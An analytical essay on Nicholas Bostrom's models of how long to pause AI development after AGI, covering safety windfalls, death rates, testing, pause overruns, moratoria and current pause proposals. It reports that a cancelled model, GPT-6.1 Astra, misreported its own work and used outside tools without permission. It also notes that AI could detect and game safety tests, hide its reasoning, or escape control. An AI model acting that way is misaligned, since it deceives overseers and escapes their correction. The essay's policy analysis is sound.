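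The launch thresholds explain why, because they rise as safety progress slows. With discounting and the better life after launch, but without risk aversion, the threshold is 3% when safety improves by 70% a year, 12% when it improves by 25%, and 37% when it improves by 5%. If AGI is already here and the risk starts at 50%, it falls to 35% after 3.6 months. Progress then slows to 25% a year, but the risk is still above the new threshold of 12%, so the planner keeps waiting. After 1.3 years the risk is 26%. Progress slows to 5% a year, the threshold rises to 37%, and the planner launches that day. The best pause would still have been 1.3 years if the risk on that day had been anywhere between 12% and 37%.

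So the best pause length in the model depends largely on the schedule of progress that Bostrom assumed. If the period of 25% progress lasted three years instead of one, the best pause in this example would be 3.3 years. The table is not evidence that the burst will be short, because he assumed that it would be. It does show that, across a wide range of starting risks, someone who expects a burst should wait until it fades and then launch.

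Without the burst of safety progress, the best pause is shorter at moderate risk and longer at high risk. If safety kept improving by 5% a year after AGI arrived, a planner facing a 20% risk would launch at once, because the burst was the only reason to pause at that level of risk. A planner facing a 50% risk would wait nearly six years. Both figures again leave out risk aversion.

### Hurrying to reach AGI

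Bostrom next lets the planner shorten the period before AGI as well as choose the length of the pause. Suppose AGI is five years away, the risk that it kills everyone starts at 50%, and research before then reduces that risk by 5% a year. If AGI arrives on schedule, the best pause is 1.3 years, so the launch comes 6.3 years from now with a 20% risk. If the planner can skip those five years, it is better to do so and launch 1.3 years from now, even though the risk rises to 26%.

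This pattern is common in his results. Speeding up is possible in six of the eight scenarios. Those six produce 42 results, and in 34 of them the best launch date comes before AGI would have existed by default. The default date hardly affects the best launch date. With a 50% risk and slow research, the planner launches 1.3 years from now whether AGI would by default have been 5, 10 or 20 years away. One reader called this the "Tokyo Drift strategy", in which the driver accelerates towards a cliff, pulls the handbrake at the last second and slides along the edge.

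Bostrom suggests that technical difficulty may largely determine when AGI arrives, and nobody can simply choose to skip twenty years of research, so these results are best read as showing whether to speed up or slow down AI development. But they leave out most of the risks of trying to change its pace. In the model, hurrying sacrifices only the safety work that would have been done in the skipped years. A rush to AGI would also give the world no chance to adapt to weaker systems first. Bostrom lists the same problem among the dangers of a badly designed pause, which could be followed by a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

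The extra risk needed to cancel the benefit of hurrying depends on the death rate. In the five-year example, without risk aversion, the rushed launch stops being better once its risk rises from 26% to about 33%. But with the real death rate of about 0.76%, it stops being better at 27%, so tired engineers or an unprepared government could make hurrying a mistake by adding less than one percentage point of risk.

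### If the death rate changes during the pause

AGI-level systems might change how many people die even before their official launch. Bostrom expects a sudden change to be for the worse. Specialised AI could spread the ability to make biological weapons, control swarms of drones, destabilise politics or raise the stakes enough to start a major war. Medicine would improve too, but trials and distribution take time. He therefore calculates the best pause with the death rate doubling at AGI, and again with it falling at once to the level he expects after a successful launch. These are his results when AGI is already here and research is slow:

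| Yearly death rate during the pause | From 5% | From 20% | From 50% | From 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles to 5% | 2.9 months | 6.6 months | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| Stays at 2.5% | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| Falls to 0.07% | 4.9 months | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 18.0 years |
| Falls to 0.07%, with 1.5% discounting | 1.3 years | 5.1 years | 14.9 years | 33.8 years |

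At a 20% risk, the best pause lasts 1.3 years whether 2.5% of people die each year or almost nobody does. Progress slows so sharply after that point that even a planner who loses little by waiting would gain too little from a longer pause. A lower discount rate removes much of this effect, because the planner then gives more weight to the centuries that a failed launch would destroy.

The row labels can mislead, because the real death rate is closer to the 0.07% in the optimistic rows than to the 2.5% in the middle one. A rate of 5% would mean about 415 million deaths a year, more than six times the present number. At the real rate, and without risk aversion, the best pause with a starting risk of 20% is still 1.3 years. With a starting risk of 50%, it is about two years if the five-year phase brings 5% progress a year, and 6.2 years if it brings 10%. So with a realistic death rate, the pause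 should be short only if progress becomes very slow after the burst.

A longer pause would be justified as soon as people could foresee a cure for ageing that didn't depend on AGI. In Bostrom's example, people become confident that age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. A fifty-year wait for AGI would then lead to about as many deaths as a ten-year wait would now. He counted the chance that weaker AI would speed up longevity research as another reason to start any pause as late as possible.

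### Letting safety tests decide

If the launch date is fixed in advance, the planner can't use what researchers learn along the way. In another model, Bostrom assumes that nobody knows how dangerous the finished AGI is, and that seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, are equally likely. Researchers run a pass-or-fail test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and after each result the planner decides again whether to launch.

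| Years until AGI | Research | Average pause without tests | Average pause with tests | Risk at launch without tests | Risk at launch with tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% a year | 3.9 years | 5.1 years | 22.9% | 20.6% |
| 0 | 10% a year | 6.3 years | 4.2 years | 15.4% | 16.9% |
| 5 | 5% a year | 1.3 years | 3.2 years | 20.2% | 17.3% |
| 5 | 10% a year | 1.5 years | 3.0 years | 15.1% | 11.5% |
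| 20 | 5% a year | 1.3 years | 0.9 years | 9.4% | 9.6% |

Tests lengthen the average pause in four of Bostrom's eight scenarios and shorten it in the other four. In the second row, they shorten it by two years and slightly raise the average risk at launch, because the planner stops waiting on systems that keep passing. Tests raise expected welfare in every scenario, but by less than 4%. Bostrom attributes the small gains to his assumption that the tests are infrequent and weak.

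A planner who does not know the risk also waits longer. In the first scenario, if a system's true risk is only 1%, the planner waits 1.4 years on average, because at first they cannot tell that it is safe. A planner who knew the risk would launch immediately. If the true risk is 50%, the average wait is 4.9 years, compared with 1.3 years for a planner who knows the risk. Real decision-makers will be closer to the uncertain planner, so the longer waits are probably a better guide to how long a pause should last.

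The timing of the tests is rather artificial. Bostrom ties them to safety progress, so if research after AGI is slow, the first three tests come after about 2, 7 and 20 months, and the fourth only after six years. His reason is that designing good tests is part of safety work. That is reasonable, but a laboratory could surely test more than once in four years. He also assumes that the tests err at random, but an AI that wanted to be launched and could recognise a test might pass every one.

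He adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to change their plans because of the results.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped a model called GPT-6.1 Astra that it had planned to release in October, Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it had got worse in two ways: it was not always honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

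In this case, a leading company found a problem in a model it was about to launch and decided not to release it. This fits Bostrom's argument in one respect, because the tests that led to the decision could not have been run before the model existed.

The decision was also much easier than the one he describes. Gangwar (2026) noted in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two further GPT-6 models the week before. Customers already had a strong model to use, and no cure depended on the new one. A company that had just built the first AGI would have far more to lose by holding it back. Tests also detected the faults in this case, so it provides little evidence about a system able to hide its faults.

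OpenAI also kept developing models, and said it would work on the safety of future ones that it expected to be even more capable. In Bostrom's model, the system stays the same during the pause while its risk falls. GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable than its predecessor but did worse on safety tests, so a new model can undo some of the safety progress. One commenter on Katja Grace's *AI pause the case for ASAP* (2026) argued that stopping public release without stopping development is in many ways worse than useless. Another thought it roughly neutral, because it slightly weakens the incentive to build new models but keeps outsiders from examining them. Scrapping a single release seems harmless compared with stopping public release altogether, but it restricts only deployment, and the longer pauses in Bostrom's tables would need more than limits on deployment.

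### Whether the burst will come

Research on existing models gives some support to the idea of a windfall. A 2025 essay on Anthropic's alignment blog proposed "putting up bumpers" around early AGI systems, like the rails that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers would examine a model's internal workings, try to provoke bad behaviour and monitor it after release, so that they could correct a misaligned model rather than needing to get everything right the first time. The essay argued that, even without new breakthroughs, this could remove almost all of the risk that developers unknowingly let misaligned agents of roughly human-expert ability cause severe harm. Developers can do this work only once the model exists. However, the claim covers AI at about the level of a human expert, while Bostrom's launch leads to superintelligence.

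The larger hope is that AI itself will do the safety research, since thousands of copies of a capable system could run experiments day and night. Gan uses a rate from the AI Futures Project at which the danger halves every 2.9 months. At that rate, the first 3.6 months would remove 58% of the risk, about twice what Bostrom assumes. The rate is also a judgement, but compared with it, Bostrom's 70% a year does not seem especially optimistic for someone who expects a burst of safety progress.

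Several things could make the burst smaller. Humans still have to check the AI's work. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, which summarises a draft plan for AI companies, describes a point at which smarter AI would stop speeding up safety research, because people would have to slow it down until they understood what it had done. Some of the most important questions may also be conceptual, with no experiment to test the answers. In *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, Michael Dickens (2026) expects AI to speed up capabilities more than safety, because AI tends to be best at tasks whose results are easy to measure, and making AI more capable is such a task. A well-enforced pause would stop companies from using AI that way, but it would not make the AI any better at safety research.

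Newer models are also becoming harder to assess, because they can more often recognise a test and can do more reasoning that nobody sees.

A more basic problem is that an AGI in a laboratory may already be dangerous. In Bostrom's model it does no harm until launch, but a real one might escape human control during the pause and kill everyone. If the risk starts at 20%, the first 3.6 months of research remove 6 percentage points, so this part of the pause would be worthwhile even with a 2% chance of escape. The following year removes only 3.5 points, so a 3.5% chance of escape during that year would cancel the benefit, even before counting deaths from other causes. A planner who feared escape could switch the system off, but would then also lose most of the burst of research progress.

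The same danger exists on the way to AGI. In a discussion under *AI risk timelines 10 chance by year x should be the headline*, one commenter was confident that AI could make practical safety research at least ten times as productive while adding no more than 1% a year to existential risk. Another agreed, but only if AI development stopped at roughly its current level. This commenter thought that, at the present pace, companies would not stay at such a relatively safe level long enough to do the research.

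### Who favours a late pause

The *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* contains the most detailed case for stopping late. Under its draft plan, a responsible company that is 1 to 12 months ahead of its rivals would, by default, stop making its AI more capable once the AI could automate both AI research and safety research. The reason, which is close to Bostrom's, is that the later the company slows down, the more safety work its AI can do in each month of the pause.

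The plan includes little about the deaths that delay would cause. The scarce resource in the plan is the company's lead, which the company can use only once. Suppose it has six months to use and the risk is 20%. At Bostrom's rates, ordinary research before AGI reduces the risk by 5% a year, so six months of it would lower the risk to 19.5%. Six months just after AGI would lower it to 13.2%. The company would clearly do better to wait until just after AGI to pause, provided that it reaches AGI safely.

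The roadmap says that continuing to this level would probably mean a substantial risk of AI takeover, and it describes takeover by misaligned AI as arguably the most likely outcome of the plan. It recommends stopping earlier if methods for controlling AI fail earlier, or if the company has a large lead. It also recommends slowing down early if rivals abroad advance mainly by stealing the leader's work, because a slower leader would then slow them down too. In this plan, a late pause is the best use of very little time, so someone with more time would have less reason to take the same risk.

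Other writers want the slowdown to come late but last much longer than Bostrom's. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes plans that allow less time for safety work when there is less political will: about ten years with strong international cooperation, one to three years with the support of the US government, and two to nine months if a leading company acts alone. Bostrom's usual answers match the two shorter timelines, but his planner could wait longer and chooses not to.

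The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends something like the ten-year version. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the project believes people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. In *AI 2040*'s scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. Less advanced AI spreads through the economy in the meantime. By the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans do paid work, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

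Bostrom's pause holds back nearly all the benefits until launch. If governments hold back only superintelligence and let companies use human-level AI to discover drugs and run laboratories, many of the medical benefits may arrive during the pause, which would lower the cost of delay. The situation would then be more like the rows of his table in which the death rate falls and the best pause can last for years or decades. Widespread use would also give AI more chances to cause harm before superintelligence arrives, so this kind of pause depends heavily on human-level AI being controllable.

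### Whether late is too late

*Stop AI Now*, an essay from the newsletter The Real AI, argues that a late pause can work only if people know where the danger begins, they stop before reaching it, and nobody disables the means of stopping in the meantime. The essay is pessimistic about all three and concludes that AI development should stop now.

The first is difficult because writers who favour a late pause have different moments in mind. Bostrom's pause would begin when an AGI-capable system exists, and the roadmap's when AI can automate AI and safety research. Dickens describes human-level AI as AI that can do most jobs as well as skilled people. Anthropic asked in June 2026 for a way to slow or pause frontier AI, and The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* describes the trigger as AI that improves itself faster than society can manage. These moments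 might come years apart, so a company that had passed one could say it was waiting for another. The roadmap expects companies to push past the levels at which they ought to stop.

Whether a pause comes in time depends partly on how quickly governments can act. Grace argues that nobody can pause AI the moment they decide to, and that AI would go on becoming more dangerous while governments argued. Some of her readers were less worried. One cited the US government's recent controls on Anthropic's model Fable as a sign that it can act quickly at home, even if an agreement with China would take longer. Acting that quickly would be enough for a first halt after a frightening incident, unless the incident were itself an irreversible catastrophe.

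Dickens thinks the political obstacles will grow as well. Human-level AI would be enormously profitable, so its owners would fight harder against a pause. If the AI could do the work of a research team, enforcers would find it harder to catch people working in secret. A company close to building it would have to weigh a certain loss from pausing against an uncertain danger from continuing, and he doubts it could do so fairly. He hopes public opinion will be a strong force in the other direction. People already dislike AI, and if it begins to take their jobs, they may demand a pause that they would not support today.

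Part of the disagreement is about whether an early pause would make a later one less likely. Bostrom worries that people would think an early pause had been pointless and refuse another when it was needed. Grace expects an early pause to make a later one more likely, because governments would have set up the necessary systems and learned how to use them, and the public would have seen that stopping was possible. Her readers argued about what to learn from the Covid-19 pandemic, which led to better vaccine programmes but also a lot of hostility to restrictions. One reader gave about even odds that an early pause would make a later one more likely, and there is little evidence for a much higher or lower estimate.

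If an early pause doesn't use up the chance for a later one, both could happen. Safety research during the early pause would lower the risk before AGI, and the safety windfall would still come afterwards. With Bostrom's rates, five extra years of cutting the risk by 5% a year would reduce a 50% risk to 39%, and a 1.3-year pause after AGI would then bring it down to 20%, compared with 26% without the early pause. His results on hurrying involve the same comparison in reverse. The extra years are not worthwhile at his death rate, but at the real one their benefits and harms are almost equal. A modest chance that the late pause would never happen, or would come after AI had already escaped control, would then be enough to justify them.

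Governments could also prepare for a pause now and begin it later. One of Grace's readers argued that a pause needs working infrastructure first, whenever it happens. Tracking chips, agreeing on tests and negotiating the terms of a halt would not delay any medicine as long as AI development continued, and would make a late pause easier to carry out. But these steps would not show when AI had become dangerous, so people who think it may already be close to that point would still want to pause first and build the infrastructure afterwards.

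## Whether a short pause would stay short

In Bostrom's models, a planner works out the best launch date and the launch happens then. Bostrom also describes how a pause could come about, with a leading developer using up its lead by waiting, a government imposing a moratorium, or many countries agreeing on a ban. In reality, the length of any such pause would depend on who could end it and what they wanted once it was under way.

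### Who can end a pause

A developer that builds AGI before its rivals can pause and use its lead for extra safety work. Nobody has to decide when this pause ends, because it serves no purpose once a competitor catches up. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no regulator and is unlikely to end with people giving up on superintelligence. The competitor might agree to wait too, but keeping every company paused gets harder as more of them reach the same level.

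Such a pause would probably be very short. Bostrom estimates that current leads over competitors are a few months. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the whole United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Six months would cover the initial 3.6 months of rapid safety progress in Bostrom's model, but less than a quarter of the productive year that follows.

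A government moratorium can last longer, and it can continue after the reasons for it are gone. Bostrom thinks officials who stop development to fix a technical problem can lift the ban once they have fixed it. He thinks a ban brought about by a mass movement against AI would be harder to lift, because the movement would have made the idea of superintelligence disreputable. Foreign competition still puts a rough limit on how long a moratorium can last, since few governments would keep one in place while another country pulled ahead.

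An international ban removes that limit. If every capable country observes the ban, nobody falls behind by waiting, so it can last as long as safety requires, or forever. Treaty law could also make the ban harder to end. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a treaty with no rules for ending or leaving it generally ends only if every party consents, so one government that liked the ban could keep it formally in force. Great powers are less constrained in practice. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, although that treaty had no end date. A ban would be most likely to become permanent if both the American and Chinese governments had grown comfortable with it.

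Bostrom also mentions a more limited agreement, in which the two countries suspend large training runs for a fixed period and inspectors check that the biggest data centres are idle.

### Putting off the launch

People often discount the immediate future much more steeply than later years. Bostrom gives the example of someone who has decided to swim but hesitates to get into the cold water. A constant discount rate would have to be about 50% a minute to explain this hesitation.

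The same habit could delay a launch repeatedly. Suppose a launch brings 10 units of harm on the day, through fear and danger, and 15 units of benefit later. A leader gives half weight to anything that isn't immediate. A year ahead, the leader weighs 7.5 units of benefit against 5 of harm and sincerely plans to go ahead. On the day, the harm counts in full, so the leader weighs 7.5 against 10 and postpones the launch for another year. A leader with a constant discount rate would not reverse the plan in this way.

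But steep discounting could also tempt a company to launch early if it expected large profits within months and danger only later.

A pause could also overrun because new people take over the decision. Healthy middle-aged adults may do best by waiting decades, and by then a new group of healthy adults has its own reasons to wait. In the basic model with 10% safety progress, a 40-year-old should wait until the risk falls to 1.2%. But political leaders are often much older. For someone with a mortality hazard of 1.5% a year, the threshold is about 12%, so leaders who followed their own interests would end the pause much sooner.

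### Stigma

In a 2023 interview that *Bostrom Goes Unheard* quotes, Bostrom worried that fear of AI might grow until nobody could say anything good about AI, and that this attitude would then become permanent. He compared public concern to a wrecking ball that nobody can control finely. He still thought humanity would probably build advanced AI eventually, and he wanted slightly more concern than there was at the time. But attitudes had changed fast in a year, and he thought several more years like it would lead to something close to a permanent ban.

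Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied that overreaction was a real risk but underreaction was far more likely and would do more harm. He added that if humanity survives, society will probably have been too cautious at some point, because real policies are seldom well judged. *Bostrom Goes Unheard* sides mostly with Bensinger and puts the chance that humanity never builds AGI between 1% and 10%, assuming AGI is not too technically difficult and civilisation survives the next few decades.

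Concern has grown a lot since then, but in late 2026 the leading companies were still developing more capable models. That is some evidence for Bensinger's view, though a single frightening accident could change attitudes much faster than three years of argument have.

### The case against an indefinite pause

In 2023, one critic of pausing gave a 10 to 50% chance that governments would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date. Governments might write an indefinite ban into law, keep extending a temporary one, or regulate so strictly that nobody could comply. The critic thought a temporary ban would tend to continue by default.

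A pause meant to be short might last longer for two reasons. First, if companies may resume only once they can prove that a new system is safe, they have to rule out that it is hiding its intentions. Nobody knows how to do that, and it might take decades to learn. Second, chips and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, so the jump in capabilities when it ends would grow each year. A government that hesitated to lift the ban after two years would then have more reason to hesitate after five.

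Institutions could also prolong a pause. An agency that enforces a ban employs people whose jobs depend on the ban, and Finke notes that some groups might spend money to keep an agreement in place even after AI development had become safe.

The critic also argued that a very long pause would require something like a global police state. The price of computing has halved roughly every two to three years, so even if a ban made chips eleven times as expensive, the price would fall back within seven to ten years. Better algorithms would offset the ban even sooner. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor small laboratories and perhaps ordinary computers, and every country would be tempted to cheat, as some now profit from being tax havens.

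One defender of pausing answered that people and states would almost certainly abandon the pause before accepting a police state. This is a good reply to the worry about tyranny, but if it is right, the pause might not last. Another defender said that under a moratorium, experts could clear particular systems as safe while the ban on dangerous ones continued. The critic was unsure whether a brief pause would do more harm than good.

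Opponents of a pause sometimes argue that nobody can stop AI, and sometimes that stopping it would be dangerously easy. Both worries can be reasonable, because a loosely enforced ban might fail and a strict one might become permanent, but they can't both be strong objections to the same ban.

### How much an overrun would matter

The basic model gives a rough idea of how small the chance of a permanent ban must be for a pause to be worth starting. With a 20% starting risk, 10% safety progress a year and the real death rate of 0.76%, the best wait is about eleven years. That wait gives people now alive 1,217 expected years, compared with 1,120 for an immediate launch and 40 if the launch never comes. The pause is therefore worth starting if the chance that it becomes permanent is below about 8%. If the starting risk is 50%, the limit is about 40%.

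With Bostrom's higher death rate and a 20% risk, the best pause lasts eight months, and its benefit is so small that a one-in-a-thousand chance of the pause becoming permanent would cancel it. Someone who accepts that death rate should therefore favour a pause that ends by itself, or no pause.

An overrun that eventually ends is much less serious than a pause that becomes permanent. On the same assumptions but with the real death rate, the eleven-year pause could stretch to about thirty years before an immediate launch would have been better, or to a little over twenty if the death rate rises as the present population ages. These figures hold only if safety research keeps its pace throughout. The loss to future generations from never building advanced AI would be a further reason to avoid a permanent ban.

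### Earlier moratoria

| Restriction | Planned length | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments, 1974 | Until scientists had met to assess the hazards | They met in 1975 and replaced the halt with safety rules |
| US funding for some research that could make viruses more dangerous, 2014 | Until a review was complete | Funding resumed in 2017 under new rules |
| American, British and Soviet nuclear tests, 1958 | One year at first | The Soviet Union resumed in 1961; a 1963 treaty banned all but underground tests |
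| Older German nuclear reactors, 2011 | Three months | Germany gave up nuclear power and closed its last reactors in 2023 |
| Washington Naval Treaty on warships, 1922 | About 14 years | Japan gave notice and the treaty ended in 1936 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1970 | 25 years | Members extended it indefinitely in 1995 |
| New START treaty on nuclear weapons, 2011 | 10 years | The United States and Russia extended it once, by five years, and it then expired |

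The DNA halt is the best example of a pause that stayed short. The scientists who stopped wanted to resume, and they had a definite task to finish first, writing rules for handling the new organisms safely. The funding pause on virus research lasted three years but ended similarly.

Germany is the usual example of a short pause that became permanent, as its three-month nuclear moratorium did after the Fukushima accident. But the country had already passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002 and had only recently postponed the closures, so the accident revived an old policy more than it created a new one. Bans on human cloning have also lasted, perhaps because few people feel they lose much from them.

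As with the DNA halt, many capable people would push to end an AI pause, and far more money would be at stake. As with German nuclear power, much of the public already dislikes the technology. But Germany could get electricity from other sources, while a country that gave up superintelligence might have no other way to get the same cures. These cases suggest that an AI pause could easily last years longer than planned but is less likely to become permanent. They are too few and too different from AI to support a numerical estimate.

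The naval treaty and New START show a different danger. Rival powers let both end when at least one of them no longer wanted the limits, whether or not the world had become safer.

### Work that moves elsewhere

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. For example, developers might move to less cooperative countries or continue in secret. An exemption for national security would shift AI from companies to the military, where Bostrom expects less openness, more destructive uses and perhaps less competent safety work. The shift could also make a coup easier.

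Scher and colleagues estimate that even an agreement between the United States and China would gain only a couple of years if nobody enforced it elsewhere, so they propose a worldwide halt. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. This could also deal with military exemptions if armies let inspectors in, because an army's data centre is as hard to hide as a company's.

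*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that even a slowdown limited to American companies would slow Chinese ones, because Chinese companies learn from American models and would have fewer advances to copy or steal. China would then take longer to catch up, but the delay would not last indefinitely. Cooperation with China may also be difficult. According to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, China called the American talk of a slowdown a "Cold War tactic".

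Many of the dangers on Bostrom's list are ways a pause could fail, and advocates can fairly say that a global, well-enforced pause would avoid them. But a campaign for a complete pause may produce an incomplete one, and Scher and colleagues themselves say that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. Any estimate of what a campaign would achieve should therefore include these failures, even if they are no objection to the agreement as written.

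The complete version raises the worry about tyranny again, because it involves tracking chips and interviewing researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course carries a greater risk of tyranny, because an aligned superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built.

### Hardware and algorithms that accumulate

A limit on the size of training runs doesn't stop chips and algorithms from improving. If these improvements accumulate during a pause, companies can use all of them at once when it ends. The world would then face a sudden jump in AI capability without having had time to adapt to weaker systems. Bostrom adds an extreme case in which the pause lasts until anyone can build superintelligence on a home computer.

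The jump could be very large. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train an AI to a given level falls to a third each year. At that rate, the same amount of computation would be 243 times as effective after five years. If chips also kept getting cheaper at the historical rate, a fixed budget would buy three to six times as much computation. Together, these changes would make the budget roughly 800 to 1,400 times as effective. This is probably too high for a real pause, since researchers find better algorithms partly by running large experiments, which a pause would restrict.

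This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well. They would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations, monitor those above 10^22, and forbid research that leads towards superintelligence, with exceptions for specialised uses such as self-driving cars. They believe enforcement is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden research.

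Their plan deals better with algorithms than with hardware. Factories could keep making AI chips, and monitored data centres could keep running existing models. They chose this so that people could still use safe AI, but they acknowledge that a country breaking the agreement might then need little time to build something dangerous. Scrapping existing AI chips and the supply chain that makes new ones would lengthen that time to perhaps a decade or more, but people would lose more of AI's benefits in the meantime.

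Another answer, from Finke, is to lift the limit in steps. If each increase is small, the accumulated progress comes into use gradually, and governments can stop if something goes wrong. This seems the most practical reply, but it works only while governments still control the chips, and every step lengthens the pause.

A pause that ends in a jump can still be better than no pause. If the risk starts at 20% and safety progress cuts it by 10% a year, a five-year pause brings it down to 11.8%. At the real death rate, the pause helps people now alive as long as the risk at launch is below about 17%, so the jump would have to add more than five percentage points of risk to cancel the benefit.

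### When current proposals would end a pause

The pauses proposed in 2025 and 2026 differ greatly in length, and most would end when a condition is met, not on a set date. Scher and colleagues want the halt to last as long as the danger does, potentially for decades. Their possible conditions for lifting it include a field of safety research with years of successes, agreement among experts that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring. They think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and they would rather have an agreement that can last too long than one that must end too soon. They also say leaders should weigh the risks and benefits of different lengths, which would allow leaders to take the cost of delay into account.

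The companies mostly want to slow down without stopping. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to help develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown, without specifying how long it should last. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus that a slowdown might soon be necessary but that no company could risk slowing down alone.

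Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that pausing made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little from the weak models of the time, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. In a second essay, in November, he still called a full pause infeasible and undesirable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that the essay proposes a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors.

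Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, disagrees about the length. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, so he wants an immediate pause on AI research followed by negotiations for an international slowdown. If the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have development resume as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

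Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. The limits could loosen as confidence in safety methods grows and as people become more capable. The leaders also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control of its future.

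| Proposal | Length | What would end or loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Potentially decades | Proven safety methods, misuse controls and a monitored global project |
| Finke | 5 years, with a possible extension of 2 | Agreed safety conditions, or the end of the term |
| Amodei | Perhaps an extra year or two | Enough time to make models safe, with outside evaluators checking |
| Lifland | Many years | Failed negotiations with a China set on racing would lead to a slow restart |
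| OpenAI, as Faisal reports | Not fixed | Growing confidence in safety, and more capable people |

A condition matches the purpose of a pause better than a date does, but people have to agree on when it is met. Finke rates progress in safety as the most accurate kind of condition and a fixed date as the easiest to verify. He found that none of the treaties he surveyed named specific conditions for ending the whole agreement, so governments would have few examples to copy. A condition can also be easy to manipulate. If a pause ended once AI had stopped causing accidents, someone who wanted to prolong the pause could cause one.

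Finke's own plan combines the two approaches. Governments would restrict AI for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for loosening the limits. If they couldn't agree on those conditions by then, they could extend the restrictions by two years or let them end. A country could also leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, because a rival outside the agreement might build a large data centre in about that time.

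Finke's plan protects against a permanent pause mainly by requiring governments to act to continue it, whereas the pause that Scher and colleagues propose would continue until governments acted to end it. Finke's approach makes it less likely that institutions will outlive their purpose, but it could also let a launch go ahead at high risk merely because negotiators ran out of time. Companies that expected the limits to expire could spend the last year preparing to train much larger models.

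## What delay costs when future generations count

Bostrom's 2026 models count only people alive today. Counting everyone who might live later adds two larger losses. A pause postpones civilisation's spread beyond Earth and its use of the resources there, and a failed AI launch could prevent both permanently. In Bostrom's 2003 paper, the loss from failure is so much larger that the loss from delay is almost negligible in comparison. On this view, the main reason to limit the length of a pause is that other dangers could destroy civilisation during it.

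### Stars that shine on nobody

Bostrom estimated how many lives could be supported by the unused energy of stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own.

| | Simulated people | Biological people |
|---|---|---|
| Stars in the supercluster | 10^13 | 10^13 |
| People per star | 10^25 | 10^10 |
| People alive at any one time | 10^38 | 10^23 |
| Lives lost per second of delay | About 10^29 | Over 10^13 |

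The larger estimate assumes that computers could run simulated people. A planet-sized computer powered by one star might perform 10^42 operations a second, and a human brain needs about 10^17, so each star could support 10^25 minds. The smaller estimate assumes only that ten billion people could live around an average star. Bostrom set aside an even larger published figure, 10^46 lives per century, because it required technology that nobody knows how to build.

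Even on the smaller estimate, settling the supercluster one second earlier would add more than ten trillion lives. To a total utilitarian, who judges outcomes by the sum of well-being across all lives, this looks like an argument for moving as fast as possible.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom still put safety first, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose a settled supercluster would support the same number of people each year for L years. If settlement starts T years late, the share of lives lost is T/L. Lowering the chance of never getting there by Δ gains a share Δ of the same total. The two are equal when

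*T = Δ × L*

If L is one billion years and Δ is one percentage point, T is ten million years, which is Bostrom's result. He put it at "over 10 million" because galaxies last for billions of years. Any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades, so he told utilitarians to make reducing existential risk their "priority number one, two, three and four".

Whether a second of delay loses 10^13 lives or 10^29 does not affect this comparison, because the loss from extinction grows in the same proportion. The comparison depends on how long civilisation would last. If it faced a 0.1% chance of destruction every year forever, it would survive for 1,000 years on average, and reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would be worth only ten years of delay. Bostrom's result therefore holds only if civilisation becomes almost perfectly safe.

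It also requires a discount rate close to zero. A planner who discounts future lives by 1% a year loses 1% of their value for every year of delay, so reducing risk by one percentage point justifies about one year of delay. Bostrom noted that utilitarians commonly reject discounting in moral questions.

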